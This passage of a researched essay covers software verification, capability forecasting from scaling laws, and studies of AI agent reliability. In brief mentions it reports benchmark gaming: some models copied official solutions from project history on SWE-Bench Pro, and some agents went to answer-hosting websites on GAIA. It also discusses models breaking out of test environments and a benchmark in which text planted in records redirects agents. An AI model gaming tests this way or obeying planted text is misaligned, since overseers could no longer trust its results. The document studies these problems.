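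Regulators require that a failure that could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by testing alone, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Certification therefore also depends on how engineers build the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard, they must trace the most critical code back to written requirements and show by tests that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If thrust reversers may open only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected them, the tests must show that the reversers stay closed when either condition alone is unmet. Manufacturers also install redundant computers, and Airbus has used formal verification on fly-by-wire software.

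These methods work only if the requirements are right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and 346 people died after a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor was giving false readings. The program did what its requirements called for, but the requirements were wrong, so the mistake was closer to a flawed proxy goal than to a programming bug.

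### What no general checker can decide

An argument from mathematics seems to rule out guarantees altogether. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument goes as follows:

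1. Suppose a checker could always say correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and build a second program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's answer about the second program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
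5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this result from harm to other properties. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

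The proof does not depend on how intelligent the program is. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run, but a 1980s home computer with enough memory could do the same. The result therefore gives no reason to think that more capable systems are harder to check.

It also leaves open whether someone can settle a particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny abstract programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016, about 40 of the programs with five internal states remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled them all in 2024 with a machine-checked proof, although no general method for such questions can exist.

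In practice, engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they choose which ones to build. The seL4 team wrote its prototype in a restricted style and proved that every function in it terminates. An operator can also refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a valid proof of safety. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The operator will reject some safe programs, but the theorem rules out only a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one.

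Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The argument about language is weak, since seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language, and has to cope with whatever programs people run on it. The argument about the world is stronger, because to prove that a system won't harm anyone, engineers would need a precise definition of harm and an accurate model of how the system's actions affect people, and they have neither. But this is a problem of specification and has little to do with the halting problem.

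A developer can guarantee that a language model halts by limiting the number of tokens it generates, because the model computes each token in a fixed number of steps. An agent can write and run programs that never stop, but its operator can cut them off after a set time.

### How much carries over to learned systems

Unlike a language model, verified software has a full specification and parts that engineers can examine one at a time. The seL4 team could write down what every system call should do, but nobody can write down what counts as a good answer to every question. Ericsson's testers could concentrate on the modules with the worst records, and a programmer can repair one function without changing the rest. Further training of a language model can change billions of weights at once, so a proof about the old model may not hold for the new one.

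Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a method called Reluplex and tested it on 45 experimental networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They could check, for example, that a network would never report the sky clear when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so there are 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible combinations of settings. Reluplex worked because it could rule out most combinations without examining them.

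Later tools can prove properties of networks with millions of weights, but usually only narrow ones. For example, they can prove that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph will change the label a network gives it, but the proof doesn't cover any other photograph. Proving that a model with billions of weights won't deceive its user would be far harder.

AI may help more by writing ordinary programs that come with proofs. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust or understand the model. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny but only 27% in Lean. Most tasks were short functions, far smaller than a kernel.

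If models can do this for larger programs, proofs would require less expert labor, which was the main obstacle for the seL4 team. Engineers could then formally verify more of the software around an AI agent, including the parts that enforce its permissions and shut it down. People would still have to write the right specification, and a model that exploits loose tests might also exploit a loose specification.

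## How well developers can forecast what the next model will be able to do

Developers often have to decide how strong to make the limits around an AI model before the model exists, so they depend on forecasts of what it will be able to do. They can forecast a model's average error in predicting text very accurately and some benchmark scores fairly well, but they are much worse at forecasting when a particular new ability will appear.

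### Scaling laws

Researchers call a language model's error on text its *loss*. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that relates loss to the size of a model, its data or the computing power used to train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

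L(C) = L_∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is computing power. L_∞ is a floor that no amount of computing power removes, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and α come from the fit. Suppose that L_∞ = 1, A = 2 and α = 0.1, and that C counts multiples of the smallest training run (all invented numbers):

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
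| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 17% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. If a developer subtracts the floor and takes logarithms, the formula becomes a straight line, log(L − L_∞) = log A − α log C. She can train a few models with little compute, fit the line to their results, and extend it to predict the loss of a model trained with thousands of times as much.

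No theorem guarantees that the line continues. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a widely used formula for the line, known as Chinchilla, with separate terms for the number of weights and the amount of training text. Developers use it to choose the best mix of the two for a given amount of computing power. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Chinchilla as a forecasting tool and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew between the small models used to fit it and the large model being predicted.

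### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate, but outsiders couldn't repeat the exercise because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and computing power secret.

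OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming skill. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, and recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest tasks and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

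The method works only if small models solve each task at least occasionally. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who runs 100 attempts will probably see only failures, which give her no trend to extrapolate. The method therefore can't forecast performance on tasks that no small model ever solves, which is where a new ability would appear.

GPT-4 also broke a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was wise when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI published no advance forecast of this improvement.

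### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, described it as a paradox that loss falls smoothly as models grow while specific abilities can appear abruptly. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

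A model's average performance across all text is easier to forecast than its performance on a specific task, much as a season's average weather is easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. Addition makes up a tiny share of all text, so a model can go from failing at it to mastering it with hardly any effect on the average. Developers can therefore be confident enough in a larger model to pay for it without knowing which specific abilities it will have. They may not discover all of them after training either. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, was designed for role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

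In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples, including unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian.

Experts can misread a model's failure. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it had only one example to learn from. Its developers suspected the design and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion weights, later beat chance.

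CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from a European think tank, concludes that nobody can safely infer a larger model's abilities from those of the current one. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI made such inferences for most of HumanEval. How far the claim holds for other abilities depends on what causes the jumps.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all n tokens are right, then

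accuracy ≈ p^n

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which isn't quite true. Suppose that answers have 20 tokens and that the error per token halves with each tenfold increase in computing power:

| Computing power | Error per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
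| 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |

On a test of 50 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, so a researcher who counted only correct answers would see the ability appear suddenly. If she counted wrong tokens instead, she would see them halve from each model to the next. She could then use the first three rows to forecast an error of 5% for the fourth model and calculate that it would answer 36% of the questions correctly.

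The evidence fits this account well for arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models got some sums completely right. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

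But a jump that comes from the scoring can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a hacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps of a break-in has not broken in. Forecasters can use Schaeffer and colleagues' findings to predict some of these jumps if they know the steps in a task and can measure how well smaller models do on them. That is easy for addition, but much harder for an open-ended task such as running a business.

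Multiple-choice questions are a harder case for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because the model has only one choice to get right. They rescored some of these tests with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve even when a model gets no better at answering the questions. For example, suppose each question has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, although both do no better than random guessing.

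*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a 40% probability, it will choose that answer when the other three have 20% each, but not when one of them has 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one.

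### The same training can produce different abilities

Researchers usually plot one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in performance comes from size or luck. Training starts from random weights, which developers can vary by changing a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so scoring alone can't explain it.

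They found a similar split in language models. They reset the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained 80 copies of each on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the training data, some of the copies with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion weights all scored about 25% or higher.

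On this evidence, both sides of the dispute are partly right. A model can have an ability that a smaller model of the same type lacks. But the chance of acquiring the ability often rises with size, and it can rise gradually. If that chance goes from 30% to 60% to 90% over three sizes, a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see the ability appear suddenly, at a size that depends largely on luck.

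In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how capabilities emerged during training in models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, though at unpredictable moments.

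The ability appeared when a model learned which earlier tokens to use, a pattern researchers call attention. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

For any one skill, larger models were more predictable than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what the first camp would expect. But whether the largest model learns the hardest skills within its reach may still depend on luck. These experiments used models far smaller than the ones those companies sell, and training a frontier model dozens of times to find out would be too expensive.

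### Forecasting benchmark scores

Two recent studies of benchmark forecasts seem to contradict each other. In one, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others it got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or had no trend. Small changes in method also mattered. On a test called CommonsenseQA, one research team's models improved steadily while another's did not. The teams' methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

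Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results at Apple. They fitted a formula directly to accuracy Q:

−log Q = A / C^α

They then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of grade-school math problems.

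The results differ mostly because Lourie and colleagues looked for a trend on every task, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. Krajewski's team also kept the training method and the mix of data fixed. When they trained models on general web text alone, the models stayed near chance on code and math, so a forecast based on computing power fails if the developer changes the data. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast.

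Forecasting methods are also improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of public models to predict how their scores would change. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

### The public record

Outsiders, who can't see a company's small training runs, have to extrapolate from published results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year.

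That steadiness is recent. Epoch AI also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year. Extending that pace from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 154 for September 2026, which is off by nearly a year of progress at the current rate.

METR's time horizons raise the same problem. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated how quickly the horizon doubles, and the answer depended on the years it included. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the horizon of 320 minutes that METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5:

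| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

These horizons are for a 50% success rate, and those for 80% are much shorter. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can use them to check which forecast comes true.

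People who forecast by judgment instead of a formula have also made large errors. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, models did better than the panel had expected.

Formulas can also overestimate progress. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because they hadn't accounted for models that compute for longer before answering. The forecast was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the time.

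Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so a model that solved all 500 tasks in the benchmark correctly might have scored only about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues may therefore have forecast the agents' skill accurately even though the predicted score was wrong.

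### Skill and choice

These forecasts all cover how well a model will perform an assigned task, not what else it might do along the way. Epoch AI's index rose at an almost constant rate, while the exploit rate of OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro rose sharply and then fell to zero. With a perfect forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill, OpenAI could have predicted that the model would be able to find official solutions in a project's history, but not how often it would copy them.

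Scaling laws mostly describe pre-training, but developers shape much of a model's behavior in post-training, which they can change without making the model larger. Krajewski and colleagues say that post-training can alter even benchmark accuracy in ways their formula doesn't capture.

A forecast of skill still helps people keep control, because a model's skill limits what it could do if it tried. A model that can't break out of a test environment won't do so, whatever its tendencies. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its work on GPT-4, arguing that knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about safety. If developers know that the next model will probably be able to break out, they can strengthen the environment first, as the second camp recommends. If the forecast is off by a year, they could strengthen it too late.

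Developers can sometimes forecast behavior too. Gao and colleagues predicted how far true quality would fall as a model exploited a flawed reward, but to do so they measured that decline directly and kept the training method the same. A company that changes its post-training with every generation doesn't have a comparable series of models to extrapolate from.

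## Whether more capable models behave more consistently

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so we could predict the next agent's score perfectly and still not know whether the agent will succeed tomorrow at a task it completed today.

Suppose two agents both score 80%. One always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. A manager who uses the first agent can find out which tasks it fails at and assign those to a person. With the second, she can't rule out failure on any task, and the agent solves the same task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

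Researchers can measure this difference by running every task several times. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

c = (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². For the first agent, p is 1 or 0 on every task, so its average score is 1. The second agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

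Inconsistency is an advantage when someone can check the results and try again. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, while a second has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Within three attempts, the second will solve about 99% of the tasks, while the first will still solve only 80%. Retrying helps with code that automatic tests can check, but not with an irreversible payment.

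### How Princeton tested 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question. The Princeton team includes Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on the case for limited permissions. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to simulated customers and changes their bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an audit had found errors in the other 24.

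Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model had that setting. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A language model searched the logs for rule violations, such as canceling a booking the customer hadn't asked to cancel.

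The team grouped its twelve measures under four headings:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- *Predictability* is about the agent's forecasts of its own success. It includes calibration and also discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
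- *Safety* covers how often the agent broke rules and how much harm that could do.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. The team left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### What improved and what didn't

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

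The gains were also uneven. The table compares two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, with scores from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
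| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy rose by about 19 points, while outcome consistency barely changed. Calibration improved most clearly, as it did in recent models generally, especially Anthropic's Claude models. The average gap between stated confidence and success rate was 27 points for GPT-5.2 and 11 points for GPT-5.5.

An agent can be well calibrated without helping its user decide which tasks to check. If it reports 70% confidence in every task and succeeds at 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which tasks it will fail. She also needs discrimination, which means the agent reports higher confidence in the tasks it gets right than in those it gets wrong. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. On open-ended work, agents have become better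 at estimating how often they fail but not at identifying the failures.

The results on rule compliance support the second camp most strongly. Recent models generally broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest. GPT-5.5's slightly lower figure in the table is a small exception. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Agents in the study also tended to use the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. This suggests that an observer could often predict that a coding agent would edit a file and run the tests, but not which it would do first.

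Most agents coped well when tools failed, but several did much worse on GAIA after Rabanser and colleagues reworded the questions. They suggest that an airline agent has few valid steps available, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search. The type of task also had a large effect on consistency. GPT-5.5's overall consistency score was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

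### Why weak models can look consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. That may be part of the explanation, but the scoring formula suggests a simpler one, because it rates an agent that fails every time as perfectly consistent.

The chess formula can illustrate this. Suppose that every task on a benchmark is equally hard, and treat each attempt as a game between the agent and the task, with no draws:

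| Agent's rating minus the task's | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 0.96 |
| −400 | 9% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| +400 | 91% | 0.67 |
| +800 | 99% | 0.96 |

As agents improve on a fixed set of tasks, their consistency first falls and then rises. Princeton's published scores, averaged over both benchmarks, show this pattern faintly. The three agents with accuracy below 30% had an average outcome consistency of 0.73. The seven between 44% and 67% averaged 0.67, and the five above 70% averaged 0.81. The least accurate agent succeeded 17% of the time but had a consistency of 0.80, almost the same as an agent that succeeded 79% of the time.

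Rabanser and colleagues noticed the same effect on GAIA's harder questions, where some models were more consistent, probably because they kept failing. Low consistency can therefore be a sign that an agent has begun to solve tasks that earlier agents never could. Users lose some ability to predict outcomes, since they used to know that the agent would fail, but they regain it if later agents master the tasks.

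An error in the study's first version made agents look less consistent than they were. The team used a variance formula that gave slightly too large a result, so any task with mixed results scored zero. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 for that task instead of 0.36. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on that version, *New Paper*, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. In the corrected results, the agents' averages range from 0.55 to 0.87.

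The team also fixed several leaks in the GAIA test. Some agents had gone straight to websites that host the answers. After making these changes and adding newer models, the team still found that, overall, accuracy had improved much faster than reliability.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, where an agent is consistent because it never fails. Today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can predict where they will fail.

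Their reply understates how much accuracy improves consistency. Because the curve (2p − 1)² bends upward, an agent's average consistency is at least the value the formula gives for its average success rate. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. If accuracy on a fixed set of tasks keeps rising, outcome consistency must become high well before accuracy is perfect.

Raising accuracy doesn't force discrimination up in the same way. An agent that settles 100,000 insurance claims a month with 99% accuracy gets 1,000 wrong, and it may be just as confident about those as about the rest. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

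The researchers also explain that they could be wrong because reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if slowly compared with accuracy. If the trend in the study's first version continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. But the researchers expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. If each step took two years, an agent that is 90% reliable today would need eight years to reach 99.999%. The study's results aren't enough to tell which projection is right.

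The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one type of scaffolding for each, and relies on a language model to judge rule violations. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

### Errors on tasks that people find easy

Users often judge whether to trust a model with a task by how hard the task looks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works for 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023. The tasks were sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and text edits. The researchers asked people how hard such tasks were, used the answers to score each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, and phrased each type of task in 15 ways.

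Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, and all the models did better on tasks that people found easier. But the models were seldom reliable even on easy tasks. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. A user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will assume it can add 3,913 and 92, and she may not check the answer.

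Zhou and colleagues found that earlier models often avoided questions, while later ones were more likely to give plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers frequently missed these errors, even on difficult questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the later models because the study counted irrelevant text as avoidance, so some of the early models' apparent caution was just an inability to respond. The larger models were also less sensitive to how the researchers phrased a question, which made them more predictable in that respect, though less so in how they failed.

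Later work has confirmed that more capable models cope better with rephrasing. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to handle small variations of the same instruction. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% on the stricter score, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%.

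The evidence on hidden errors is less encouraging, though it comes from small models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights with a stronger model at each point in an answer. Larger models started their answers with better knowledge, but the quality of those answers then declined faster. After a larger model made something up, its measured uncertainty returned to normal within one token, although the risk of another fabrication lasted much longer. The model's uncertainty was therefore a poor warning to users that more fabrications might follow.

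A single test can miss inconsistency. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessments, ran each model three times. Several models made no mistakes when they finished the job but failed completely in at least one run. A single successful run would have ranked them among the best.

### Choices between gambles

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend toward stability. In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens (here play money) and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked each question 50 times, and used the answers to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal in value to the gamble.

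The gamble is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 tokens on average. A model that only maximizes its average payoff takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9, but at 10 both options have the same average payoff, so the method gives the model a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. A lower figure means the model is avoiding risk.

They gave this test to 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. With few exceptions, newer models answered more consistently when the researchers repeated a question or changed its format, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones of the same generation. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

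Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however someone phrases the question. Their evidence is that early models came closer to the average when the format made calculating easier, such as by letting them reason in writing before choosing. This fits the earlier point that reasoning makes answers converge when a problem has one right answer.

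Models were less consistent when it was unclear which rule applied. In realistic scenarios where a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models often avoided the risk, and rewording hardly changed their choices. Small changes in wording affected their choices much more when a bad result only meant less of something, such as fewer trips.

The trend doesn't hold for all of the newest models. In a test of four of them, the standard deviation of certainty equivalents between repetitions was less than 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. This makes Opus 5 the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, was extremely cautious and often refused to choose.

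A model's consistent answers about small sums can also be a poor guide to how it will handle large ones. When the researchers raised a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, two older or smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, always valued the gamble within 4% of that average. All four of the more advanced models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored risk at $10, but at $10 million it would have accepted about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 would have accepted about 24% less.

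That caution may be what the investor wants. Opus 5 also took fewer risks when choosing for a person than for itself, which many people would consider good judgment. A model can be less uniform because it responds to relevant differences between situations, so the same result can be read as a strength or a weakness. The study is limited to even odds and mostly hypothetical choices, and its results aren't presented as predictions of how agents will act.

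### Agents whose surroundings interfere

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents on 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps. They ran each task in its normal form, then added up to four hazards, first one at a time and then all together:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, the user has chosen a new password, and a contact called Michael emails to suggest a different one.
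- Text planted in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message asks the agent to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- The agent makes a change and gets an error that doesn't reveal whether the change went through.

The user's goal and the correct result were the same in every version. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards were present:

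| Models | Normal tasks | With all hazards | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 40.6 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% | 63.0 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% | 64.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 18.3 | 20% |
| Five strongest, average | 92.9% | 46.3% | 46.7 | 50% |
| Five weakest, average | 44.0% | 19.5% | 24.5 | 56% |

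The strongest and weakest groups lost about the same share of their successes. Lia and Dipta emphasize that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points, but a model that succeeds 44% of the time can't lose 46.7 points. The strongest group still solved more than twice as many tasks as the weakest.

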